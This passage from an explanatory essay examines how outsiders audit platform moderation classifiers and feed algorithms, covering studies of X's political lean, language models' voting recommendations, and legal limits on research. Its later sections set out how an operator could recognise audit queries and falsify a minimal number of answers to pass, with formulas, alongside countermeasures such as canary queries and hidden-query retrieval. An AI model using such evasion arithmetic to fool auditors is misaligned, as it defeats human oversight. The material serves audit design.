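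Solarova and colleagues mention several alternatives that policymakers have overlooked, including regular rotation of auditors and independent, state-funded auditing bodies. Rotation makes each client less valuable to an auditor, and a new firm may notice problems the old one had got used to. Some EU rules on other kinds of audit already require rotation. The DSA's ten-year limit is a weak version that can't force any platform to change firms until the 2030s. But rotation could also help a platform get rid of an auditor that criticizes it, if the platform still picks the replacement. A fixed term of perhaps three years, which the platform couldn't end early without the regulator's consent, would make it harder to repeat what X did.

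Good experimental evidence supports changing who chooses and pays auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

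Auditors under the old system tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was often higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited later polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from pooled fees and how much from repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to measure again than a moderation error. But the auditors in both groups came from the same pool of firms, which suggests the terms of their employment mattered a great deal.

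The EU could adopt a similar system fairly easily. The largest platforms already pay the Commission an annual supervisory fee, as Peers notes, so the Commission could collect audit fees in the same way. The DSA already lets the Commission appoint outside auditors to help it monitor a platform, though their work doesn't replace the yearly audits.

The main objection to letting a regulator choose the auditor is that the regulator may have interests of its own. A government that wanted friendlier coverage could pick an auditor who would find fault with a hostile platform. Assigning auditors by lottery from a list of qualified firms, as in Gujarat, would reduce that risk, but someone would still have to decide which firms were on the list.

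Graded assurance levels would show more clearly how much an audit proves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels for leading AI companies, ranging from audits over a limited period to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. Financial auditors have long distinguished "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, but every verdict in a DSA audit must meet the "reasonable" standard, whether the auditor experimented on the algorithm or looked at a settings page.

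For classifiers, the lowest grade could mean that the auditor only read documents. A middle grade could mean that the auditor measured error rates for groups chosen by someone else, and the highest could mean that the auditor was also able to test the live system without warning throughout the year. An advertiser or a regulator could then ask for a particular grade. But grades wouldn't make a dependent auditor more willing to report problems, and a platform that could choose its own grade would probably choose a low one unless the law set a minimum.

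## Can outsiders test a system without the operator's help?

An audit depends on the operator's cooperation, and usually on an auditor the operator chose. Outsiders can avoid both with a black-box test, in which they send inputs to a system and study only its outputs. These tests can give good evidence that a system treats two groups differently, but they are much worse at showing why. They also miss favouritism that is rare or depends on who the user is.

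### Four ways to test from outside

The simplest test compares inputs that differ in one feature, like the two posts in the first section, only one of which names the operator. But testers find only the effects of features they think to vary, and pairs that vary only the text would miss a list of exempt authors. On a live platform, a spam filter may also remove the second post because it resembles the first. Testers can reduce this problem by using many accounts and choosing at random which version each one posts.

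Outsiders can also vary the user by creating test accounts, or sock puppets. Researchers give the accounts different ages, locations or politics, and record what the platform shows or removes. But the platform may treat new accounts without real friends differently from established ones. Test accounts also can't easily join the groups that an operator is most likely to favour, such as advertisers with years of heavy spending. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters partly got around this by buying his test ads through resellers of Meta's agency accounts.

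Real users can donate data, for example by installing a browser extension that records their feeds. This is the best way to learn what established users see. But the volunteers may be unusual, and an advertiser that the system favours has no reason to volunteer. Two volunteers also differ in many ways at once, so researchers learn more by comparing two versions of the same person's feed.

Many companies also sell access to their models through an API, a developer interface that lets a program send thousands of queries an hour. Paired tests are cheap there, and other users don't see the test posts. But the API may not run the same model, instructions and filters as the public product. With all four methods, an operator that recognises the test could also change the system's answers.

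### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a network removes 10% of harsh posts about other companies and 12% of equally harsh posts about itself. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists, and want at least an 80% chance, called the power of the test, of detecting a real one. If the two removal rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of posts they need in each group is roughly

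$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

For 10% and 12%, that is about 3,840 posts about the network and as many about other companies.

| Removal rates to tell apart | Posts needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 20% | About 40 |
| 10% and 12% | About 3,840 |
| 10% and 11% | About 14,750 |
| 0.10% and 0.12% | About 431,000 |

Halving the gap between the two removal rates roughly quadruples the number of posts the test needs. In the last row, the network is still a fifth more likely to remove posts about itself, but removals are so rare that the test needs more than a hundred times as many posts as it does when the rates are 10% and 12%.

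Paired inputs can make the test much smaller, because the two versions differ only in the name. Suppose naming the network changes the verdict from "keep" to "remove" in 2% of pairs and never does the reverse. With about 400 pairs, a tester would have an 80% chance of seeing at least six such changes. If changes in both directions were equally likely, all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time.

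Favours for a few accounts are harder to find. If an operator exempts one account in 10,000, researchers would have to sample about 30,000 accounts at random for a 95% chance of including even one exempt account, and one account would prove very little. They would do better to start with the accounts the operator has a reason to favour.

### Five million queries to moderation services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five moderation services that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's subsidiary Jigsaw offer to other companies. They sent the services five million queries drawn from four datasets. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech, so they wrongly flagged replies that argued against hate, slurs that the targeted group had reclaimed, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people.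 All five also missed a lot of implied hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

This kind of testing costs very little. Microsoft charged $0.40 per 1,000 calls, so testing the 7,680 posts needed to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 12% would cost about $3. Jigsaw's service was free but allowed only one query per second, so the same test would take a little over two hours.

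The errors affected particular groups, but they probably don't reflect the providers' interests. Earlier research found similar faults in freely available models, and Hartmann and colleagues trace such faults partly to training data in which the names of these groups often appear alongside abuse. The audit also doesn't show what any particular social network removes, because a customer of these services can set its own threshold.

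The audit didn't test whether the services favour their own providers, but a tester could use the same method to do so. For example, they could send Amazon's service thousands of angry complaints about Amazon, along with copies that name another retailer instead. The tester should repeat the test regularly, since a provider may replace its model without notice. Hartmann and colleagues list a model date for only two of the five services.

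### Does X favour its owner or one political side?

Several studies of X, like the earlier study of Twitter, compare each user's algorithmic feed with their chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 test accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. The language model GPT-4o controlled the accounts, playing 14 personas whose backgrounds and politics came from census and survey data. It chose whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The accounts browsed both of X's feeds every day and recorded more than 200,000 views of posts.

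Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the chronological feeds and about 18.4% of the algorithmic ones, a relative increase of 23.3%. Left-leaning posts were 6.1% less common in the algorithmic feeds, but that difference could be due to chance. The increase in right-leaning posts was about the same for left-leaning personas (22.3%) as for right-leaning ones (24.5%), so X wasn't simply giving each user more of what they agreed with.

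The researchers also ran 80 copies of each persona, in four groups of 20, and changed the age, gender or location that X could see or infer. The copies had identical instructions, so any consistent difference between the groups came from X's response to the profile. Averaged over all personas, the changes made almost no difference. But 26 of the 252 estimates for individual personas were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. Some pointed in opposite directions, and an audit that reported only the average would have missed all 26.

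These accounts were new, ran during an unusually political month and behaved as GPT-4o predicted their personas would, but a study of real users found a similar lean. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 4,965 Americans in the summer of 2023. Some participants installed an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts were 19.9% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed and liberal posts were 3.1% more likely, while posts from news organisations were 58.1% less likely.

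The lean also seems to have affected people's views. Participants whom the researchers moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks became somewhat more conservative on policy and current events. The evidence on feeds comes from a small and perhaps unusual group, because only 784 of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey ran the extension at that point, even though the researchers paid extra for it.

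Other tests looked at Elon Musk's own account. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* used feeds donated by 376 people, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, in February 2023, the month of the reported boost. Musk appeared in 94 of their chronological feeds and 179 of their algorithmic ones. The US president's account appeared in 74 chronological feeds and 68 algorithmic ones.

Fortune (2024) set up 12 accounts that didn't follow Elon Musk, and all of them saw his posts within two sessions. One account still got his posts after selecting "not interested in Elon Musk". But Fortune would have needed to compare Musk with other very popular accounts to rule out a system that recommends celebrities to every new user.

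None of these studies shows that anyone tuned X to favour the right. Gauthier and colleagues point out that earlier research had found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content long before Musk bought the company. X's rightward lean may also partly reflect what right-leaning accounts post, as it probably did in February 2023.

### Asking Grok and GPT to pick a candidate

In October 2026 a research team called Convovo tested two language models on the coming US elections. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that the team used developer interfaces to ask OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. The models could search the web, and Convovo told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. The team asked about each race three times and published every answer.

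| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

When GPT chose between the two main parties, it picked the Democrat 97.4% of the time, while Grok picked the Republican 91.7% of the time. Three answers about one race aren't independent evidence, but a gap this large would be clear even with one answer per race.

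OpenAI objected, fairly, that tests of the developer interface don't represent what people experience in ChatGPT. Convovo found that the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, so its figures don't show that either app told anyone how to vote. The figures matter more for people who use other companies' products, because a company that builds a voting guide on one of these models could pass the model's lean on to its users.

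Even the developer interface may contain instructions that a tester can't see. Convovo added no system prompt, but each request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens, or pieces of text, that the team could neither read nor remove. They might only be instructions for using the search tool, or they might include instructions for handling politics.

The answers also depended heavily on the setup. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Convovo made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show which one caused the refusals.

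Grok's answers suited Musk, who has spent heavily on Republican campaigns. But GPT's lean was even stronger, and it is harder to see what OpenAI would gain from it. A lean can also come from the sources a model finds. Before Japan's election in February 2026, researchers gave five models from three companies the profiles of imaginary voters. Stanford APARC, an Asia-Pacific research centre, reports that the models overwhelmingly directed left-leaning voters to the Japanese Communist Party. The researchers attributed this to the information the models could access.

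Testing the consumer products directly would answer OpenAI's objection. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* does this every day for voters' questions about the 2026 races and has collected 274,931 answers.

### When a lean becomes evidence of tuning

A sudden change at a known date is better evidence of tuning than a steady lean, because users' habits usually change gradually. Outsiders need earlier measurements to detect a sudden change. A daily series like Voting Monitor's could date one almost to the day. For Twitter, *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) provides a snapshot from the 2022 midterm elections, just before major changes at the company. The algorithm's effects were small at that time compared with the differences between users who followed left-leaning accounts and those who followed right-leaning ones.

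Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that engagement with Musk's posts may have shifted abruptly in July 2024. They examined more than 56,000 posts by Musk and other political accounts, according to The Independent. From 13 July, views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, retweets by 238% and likes by 186%, according to QUT, the Australian university where Graham works. The other accounts in the sample didn't gain nearly as much.

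But 13 July was also the day a gunman shot Donald Trump at a rally and Musk endorsed Trump. Musk's posts would have attracted far more attention than usual even if nobody had changed the algorithm. The other accounts are a useful comparison, but none belonged to the platform's owner, who had just endorsed a candidate. Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* rightly calls the findings preliminary.

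To show tuning, someone would have to match the break to evidence of a change inside the company, such as a code edit or an engineer's message. Platformer's sources described such a change for February 2023, the multiplier for Musk's posts. Only the break is public for July 2024. xAI's published prompts sometimes showed a matching change for Grok.

A pattern of decisions that closely follows the operator's interests can also be evidence of tuning. Suppose a social network starts removing more complaints about its own billing, but not more of the equally rude complaints about its rivals' billing. A general crackdown on harassment wouldn't explain that difference. A badly designed classifier still might, but the operator would have something specific to explain.

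### Terms of service and lawsuits

Many platforms' terms of service forbid fake accounts and automated collection of posts. Since November 2024, X's terms have also set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who accesses more than a million posts in a day without permission. Morosini and colleagues stayed far below that threshold, but a platform can still close test accounts or sue over a smaller breach.

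*Sandvig v. Barr* was a US case about researchers who wanted to create fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination. In 2020 a federal judge held that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the main US anti-hacking law. That makes prosecution less likely, but it doesn't stop a platform from suing for breach of contract, so citing the case as allowing researchers to break those terms overstates the ruling.

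Operators can also obstruct research that relies on donated data. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had used a browser extension to share the political ads they saw. Facebook called this unauthorised scraping and said it had acted to protect users' privacy. The volunteers had agreed to take part, but the advertisers whose ads they shared had not.

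In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X alleged that the group had scraped posts in breach of X's terms and cost the company tens of millions of dollars in advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", and X appealed. The dismissal didn't give researchers a general right to scrape.

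In November 2023 X also sued Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had used a test account to show major brands' ads beside extremist posts. X argued that the account followed an unnatural mix of brands and extremists and kept refreshing the page until such pairings appeared. This is a reasonable objection to using the test to estimate how often ordinary users saw such pairings, but the test did show that X's systems allowed them. Media Matters laid off staff in 2024 and blamed its legal battles. A lawsuit can therefore deter testing long before a court rules.

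### Data access under Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest platforms and search engines. For data that is already public, they can ask the company directly if they are independent of commercial interests and study systemic risks in the EU. Researchers at nonprofits and universities can both qualify.

Some of the first requests under Article 40 led to disputes. In February 2025 a Berlin court issued an interim order requiring X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International public data about the upcoming German election, and X contested it. The Commission fined X that December, partly because its terms barred eligible researchers from scraping public posts.

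Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for data that isn't public. They apply through a national regulator, usually Ireland's, because many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters there. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The regulator decides whether to approve them. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but must then propose another way to provide suitable data.

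Vetted access could reveal things that black-box tests can't. Under the Commission's rules, the data researchers can request include records of moderated content and results of tests on new features. With a sample of removed posts and the classifier's scores for them, researchers could check whether the network wrongly removes its critics' posts more often than other people's. They would have to connect the request to a systemic risk, but the DSA counts harm to freedom of expression as one. An unaffiliated journalist couldn't apply, and researchers can't use this right to get data from benefits offices or insurers.

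The platform still supplies the data, so researchers need a way to check that it is complete. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compares what test accounts saw on TikTok and Instagram with what the platforms' research interfaces later returned. The accounts ran before the 2024 US election and around the 2025 German one, and the researchers queried the interfaces between March and June 2025. By then, users or the platforms may have removed some posts. Anyone looking for self-serving removals needs the posts the platform removed, and should save them before that happens.

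## What if the operator can recognise the test?

Black-box tests and audits show how a system behaves while someone is testing it. An operator that can tell which inputs come from a tester could treat those inputs fairly and all others as before. Volkswagen did something similar for years with its diesel cars' exhaust emissions.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that recognised the official emissions test. The emissions controls worked fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, because the cars would have kept passing them.

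The first doubts came from outside researchers at West Virginia University, who worked with a non-governmental organisation to measure emissions on the road and published the results in March 2014. They could show the discrepancy without knowing anything about the software. Volkswagen then gave regulators misleading technical explanations for over 18 months, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The company confessed in September 2015, after the EPA and California's regulator had demanded an explanation (California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*).

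Regulators responded by making their tests more like ordinary driving and harder to predict. That month, the EPA (2015) wrote to carmakers, telling them to expect extra tests under conditions that drivers might reasonably encounter. Good Morning America reported that Grundler, an EPA official, refused to describe the tests and told reporters that carmakers "don't need to know". In the EU, new car models have had to pass an official road test since September 2017, according to the JRC, the European Commission's research service.

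Classifiers are harder than cars to test secretly. A tester can borrow a car and drive it where its maker isn't watching, but a classifier usually runs on the operator's own computers, so the operator sees every input. Formal audits are even easier to recognise, because the auditor normally announces them and asks the operator for answers.

### How few answers an operator has to change

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows with a simple count that an operator may need to falsify very few answers to pass an audit. The auditor in this example compares how often two groups get a favourable verdict. For a social network, the groups could be lawful posts that criticise the network and other lawful posts, and the favourable verdict would be to leave a post up.

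The gap *d* is the difference between the two groups' shares of favourable verdicts. The tolerance *ε* is the largest gap the auditor accepts. Changing one answer moves a group's share by one divided by the size of that group, so a change in the smaller group has the larger effect. If the smaller group has $n_{\min}$ members, the fewest answers the operator must change is

$$m = (|d| - \varepsilon) \times n_{\min},$$

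rounded up to a whole number. In an audit of 400 posts, 200 from each group, the operator could hide an excess gap of 0.01, or one percentage point, by changing two answers.

With only 400 posts, chance alone could easily produce or hide a gap that small. The tuned classifier from the first section is a better example. It removes 20% of lawful critical posts and 1% of other lawful posts, a gap of 19 percentage points. If the auditor accepts a gap of one point, the operator has to hide the other 18. To do that, it would have to report that it leaves up 0.18 × 200 = 36 of the 40 critical posts it actually removes.

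In a larger audit, the operator needs more false answers, but they make up the same share of the total. When the two groups are the same size, that share is half the excess gap, or 9% here. Unequal groups make cheating easier. If only 40 of the 400 posts were critical, the operator would need to change only eight answers. An auditor should therefore include about as many critical posts as other posts, even though critics write only a tiny fraction of the network's posts.

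### Canary queries

An auditor can set a trap for false answers by including canary queries, test cases whose correct or normal answer it already knows. If the operator changes the answer to a canary, the auditor will notice. Godinot and colleagues give the probability of catching at least one change as

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k.$$

Here *n* is the number of queries in the audit, *m* is the number of answers the operator changes, *k* is the number of canaries, and *q* is the probability that the operator can't tell a canary from the other queries.

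Suppose the audit has 400 queries, including 20 canaries that the operator can't recognise, so *q* is 1. The auditor would have about a 9.5% chance of catching an operator that changed two answers, and about an 88% chance if it changed forty. For the 36 changes in the example above, the chance is about 85%, or about 60% if *q* is only 0.5. The auditor can't observe *q*, so any such figure is partly a guess.

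The auditor can get the known answers by having people label the cases or by sending the same cases through the operator's public service. A canary based on people's labels would not expose a tuned network that removes lawful critical posts in normal use but leaves them up during the audit, because leaving them up is the correct answer. The auditor needs a canary based on the network's normal answer, such as a critical post that it recently removed when an ordinary user published it.

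A mismatch still doesn't prove cheating, because the operator may have updated its model in the meantime, and some language models give different answers to the same input. Auditors should collect canaries shortly before the audit, run each one more than once, and look for mismatches that consistently favour the operator.

### Hiding the queries in a larger pool

Godinot and colleagues also propose a way to stop the operator from learning which cases the auditor will use. It has four steps:

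1. The auditor and the operator agree on a large pool of cases, for example from a public dataset.
2. The operator runs its classifier on the whole pool and sends the auditor a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the answers without revealing them.
3. The auditor picks cases from the pool at random and fetches only those answers.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and checks the canaries.

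The third step uses private information retrieval, a technique for looking up an entry in a database without the database's owner learning which one. In simplified form, the auditor sends an encrypted row of numbers, with a 1 at the position it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The operator can't decrypt this row but can still multiply it by its table of answers. The zeros cancel every entry except the one the auditor wants, and only the auditor can decrypt the result. A separate proof lets the auditor check that the answer came from the table the operator committed to.

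The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, so the operator reveals no more about its model. But an operator that wants to cheat must now falsify answers throughout the pool. It also needs a safety margin, because the auditor's random sample might show a larger gap than the pool does. To pass with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, it is enough for the operator to change

$$M = \left(|d| - \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right) \times N_{\min}$$

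answers, where *d* is now the gap in the whole pool, $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the pool, and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the auditor's sample. The square root is the safety margin.

The researchers trained classifiers on three public datasets and calculated what an operator would have to do to hide half of its gap. The pool was twice the size of the audit. The table shows three of their seven comparisons, with 50 canaries and a *q* of 0.8.

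| Prediction and groups | Gap before cheating (percentage points) | Answers changed in an ordinary audit | Answers changed with hidden queries | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, hidden queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 16.4 | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 2.8 | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
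| Hate speech, by language | 0.8 | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the queries quadrupled the number of changed answers, but the pool was twice as large, so the share of answers changed only doubled. The chance of detection depends on that share. In the hate speech case, the gap was so small and the groups so unequal that outsiders would almost never have caught the operator, even with 50 canaries.

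The doubling also depends on how much risk the operator will take. The calculations assume that it wants an 80% chance of passing, and the formula gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, not the minimum. In all seven comparisons, the formula's safety margin is larger than the auditor's tolerance, so the researchers assumed that the operator would erase its whole gap instead of half. An operator that accepted roughly even odds of failing could do without the margin, and would then change about the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit. Hidden queries would therefore work best where failing an audit has serious consequences for the operator.

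Retrieving the answers takes few resources. A 128-kibibyte table can hold about a million yes-or-no verdicts, and one lookup in a table that size took about a millisecond and used 8 kibibytes of data. A lookup in an 8-gibibyte table took 3.6 seconds. These times exclude the preparation. The operator also has to classify the whole pool, which should be a minor expense for a social network that already checks millions of posts a day.

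A regulator would have to impose the procedure, since an operator that planned to cheat would be unlikely to volunteer for it. The pool must also resemble the cases the classifier normally handles. If it contained only polite criticism, for example, the test could miss a classifier tuned against angry complaints.

The procedure also can't guarantee that the operator filled in the table with the classifier it uses on the public. The commitment stops the operator from changing its answers later, but the answers could be false from the start. Canaries based on normal answers could reveal false answers, but proving which model produced the table requires other techniques. Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger alternative, in which the operator runs its model on inputs that are encrypted so the operator can't read them. This leaves no shared pool to falsify, but the computation is much slower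 and often requires changes to the model.

### Checking answers against independent labels

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a way to detect false answers without hiding the queries. The auditor gathers its own cases and labels them independently. It then checks whether the operator's answers treat the groups equally and whether they agree with the labels about as often as an honest classifier's would.

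The second check can work because making the verdicts equal sometimes makes them less accurate. Suppose 70% of one group and 50% of another have jobs, and a classifier predicts who is employed. An operator that falsified its answers to show equal rates would have to misclassify some people, and the auditor could notice the extra errors.

The auditor must keep its labels secret from the operator. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an operator that knows which sets of answers the auditor would find believable can always choose one that also looks fair. The proof assumes that at least one believable set looks fair. If none did, the auditor could call the operator unfair without asking it anything. Testing a platform on a well-known public dataset is therefore risky, even if the labels are excellent.

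The auditor also has to decide how many disagreements to tolerate. If the limit is too strict, the auditor will accuse honest operators, whose classifiers also make mistakes. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest training several models on the same task and using the error rate of the best one as the limit. But if the best available model is wrong 20% of the time, an operator with a more accurate classifier can hide many false answers among the errors the auditor expects.

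The researchers tested this on celebrity photographs, comparing men and women, and on US census employment data, comparing white people with everyone else. They simulated operators that falsified their answers with standard methods for making classifiers fairer. The operators could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between the groups.

Giving the auditor more labelled examples helped in only some settings. The researchers raised the number from 100 to 5,000 in four settings, and the unfairness that an operator could hide fell to zero in only one, where the task was to tell whether a celebrity was smiling. That task is easy enough for an auditor to set a strict limit. Moderation is probably more like the three harder tasks, since the right verdict is often disputed.

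These results are deliberately pessimistic because they assume the operator receives all the queries at once and recognises every one. A researcher who sends queries gradually through ordinary accounts may do better.

Independent labels have a more basic weakness against the tuned harassment classifier. If an auditor's labels show equal treatment of the two groups, the operator can make its answers more equal without making them less accurate. The correct verdict on every lawful post is to leave it up, whether or not it criticises the network, so the network's false answers would agree with the labels better than its real decisions do. The second check would never flag them. Records of what happened to real users can expose an operator that gives the right answers only to auditors. Labels are more useful when an operator hides a difference by giving wrong answers.

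### When Facebook's feed changed during a study

A test can also mislead when the system changes for reasons unrelated to the test. In a 2023 study in *Science*, researchers led by Andrew Guess of Princeton University gave a random group of Facebook users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and compared them with users who kept the normal algorithmic one. The chronological feed showed people more content from untrustworthy sources but didn't significantly change how polarised they were. Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its authors but had no right to approve the paper before publication, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*.

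The US presidential election took place during the experiment, and Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithmic feed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that the study hadn't reported these changes. Readers might therefore conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation, when part of the effect may have come from the temporary changes.

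Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect of the emergency changes from Facebook's dataset of shared links, a product of the research partnership that had earlier given academics incomplete data. They found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election, during a period that overlapped with the experiment. The original study had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment and had not affected the chronological feed, the ordinary algorithm's share would have been only about 22% lower than the chronological feed's.

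That rough calculation probably overstates the correction. The critics date the drop from 3 November, almost six weeks into the experiment, and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Comparing views before and after an election also can't separate the effect of the emergency changes from everything else that happened. Bagchi and colleagues note, for example, that a surge in false claims about the election could have made the changes look less effective than they were.

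The original authors replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that readers shouldn't apply the results to other periods. They said their overall conclusions stood and that their paper had warned that a different ranking system might have given different results. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much.

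The reply is reasonable, but a warning about other ranking systems doesn't tell readers that this one changed halfway through. *Science* said in an editorial that the measures may have affected the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

The argument has since widened to whether Meta had too much control over such research. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), who helped write the study, agree that companies have too much power over access to data but deny that they let Meta control how the team coded its variables. Critics object in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that none of the original publications from Meta's collaborations with academics explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

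There is no public evidence that Meta changed the feed to influence the study, and the election is a much more likely reason. But a company could change its feed during a study to get a flattering result, as Bagchi and colleagues warn. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, but Meta didn't have to register changes to its algorithm. The public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. With a dated log, the researchers could have separately analysed the weeks before the changes.

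## Does publishing the code or the model weights settle the matter?

If an operator publishes its classifier, outsiders can run it on their own computers as often as they like, and the operator can't recognise their tests because it never sees them. But operators rarely publish everything, and the missing parts may determine the verdicts.

### What outsiders can do with each part

The table starts with what usually helps outsiders least. Parameters here are values the operator sets, such as thresholds, and weights are the numbers a model learns in training.

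| What the operator publishes | What outsiders can do | What the operator could still slant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Read the instructions to a language model | Training, sources, thresholds, exemptions |
| Code | See which steps exist and find exemptions written into them | The values used in each step, and the model |
| Code with parameters | Calculate how much each step counts | The model's own judgement |
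| Code, parameters and weights | Run the system on any post they have | Decisions that depend on data outsiders lack |
| All of these and the input data | Rerun past verdicts and compare the results | The input data, if nobody else has a copy |

The order is only rough, because the most useful part depends on what the operator changed. Suppose the social network tuned its harassment classifier by adding billing complaints to the training examples. Its code and parameters would look the same, but anyone with the weights could discover the change by testing a few hundred pairs of posts. If the network had instead lowered the removal threshold for posts that name it, an outsider could see the change immediately in the parameters but could not find it in the weights.

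### What X has published

On 31 March 2023 Twitter, now X, released much of the code behind its For You feed. The most informative part was the ranking formula, which Twitter published separately because it changes often, as Arvind Narayanan explains in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The system predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in each of several ways, multiplies each probability by a point value, and adds up the results:

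$$\text{score} = \sum_a v_a \, P(a).$$

Here *P(a)* is the probability of reaction *a*, and $v_a$ is its point value. A like was worth 0.5 points, a reply 13.5 and a report −369, according to *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* (Roberg, 2026). A 0.1% chance of being reported therefore lowered a post's score by 0.369 points, about as much as a 74% chance of a like would raise it. Someone who had the formula but not the point values couldn't have known that.

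The code also revealed some favours. It doubled the scores of paying subscribers' posts for people who didn't follow them, and quadrupled them for people who did. Narayanan warns that this doesn't mean two or four times the audience, because the effect of a score on reach depends on how users respond. Messing (2023) reports in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that the code appeared to remove links to competitors, perhaps only in posts from accounts the user didn't follow. The code also fed statistics on Elon Musk's posts into a system that Twitter had used to decide which new features to launch, so those statistics could have influenced the product without directly affecting the ranking.

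When Twitter published its code, it left out the trained models, the users' data and most of the code for training the models that detect rule violations. Narayanan thinks social networks generally can't release the models and the data for privacy reasons. A former Twitter executive told Fortune (2023) that showing the algorithm without the data was mostly "smoke and mirrors".

X published a rewritten system on 20 January 2026. It uses Phoenix, a model based on xAI's Grok, to predict users' reactions from their past behaviour. The release lacked the point values, the model's weights and the training data, according to heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. It therefore revealed less about the formula than Twitter had in 2023. X said it had left out the point values "for security reasons".

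Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes John Thickstun, a Cornell University computer scientist, who called X's code "redacted" and said nobody could really use it for auditing. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social networks, said he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed.

Code reveals less when a learned model does most of the ranking. *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, includes the argument that Musk no longer needs programmers to write his politics into the algorithm, because it is enough if the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. Such a slant could also arise without anyone wanting it, and the code wouldn't show whether it was intended.

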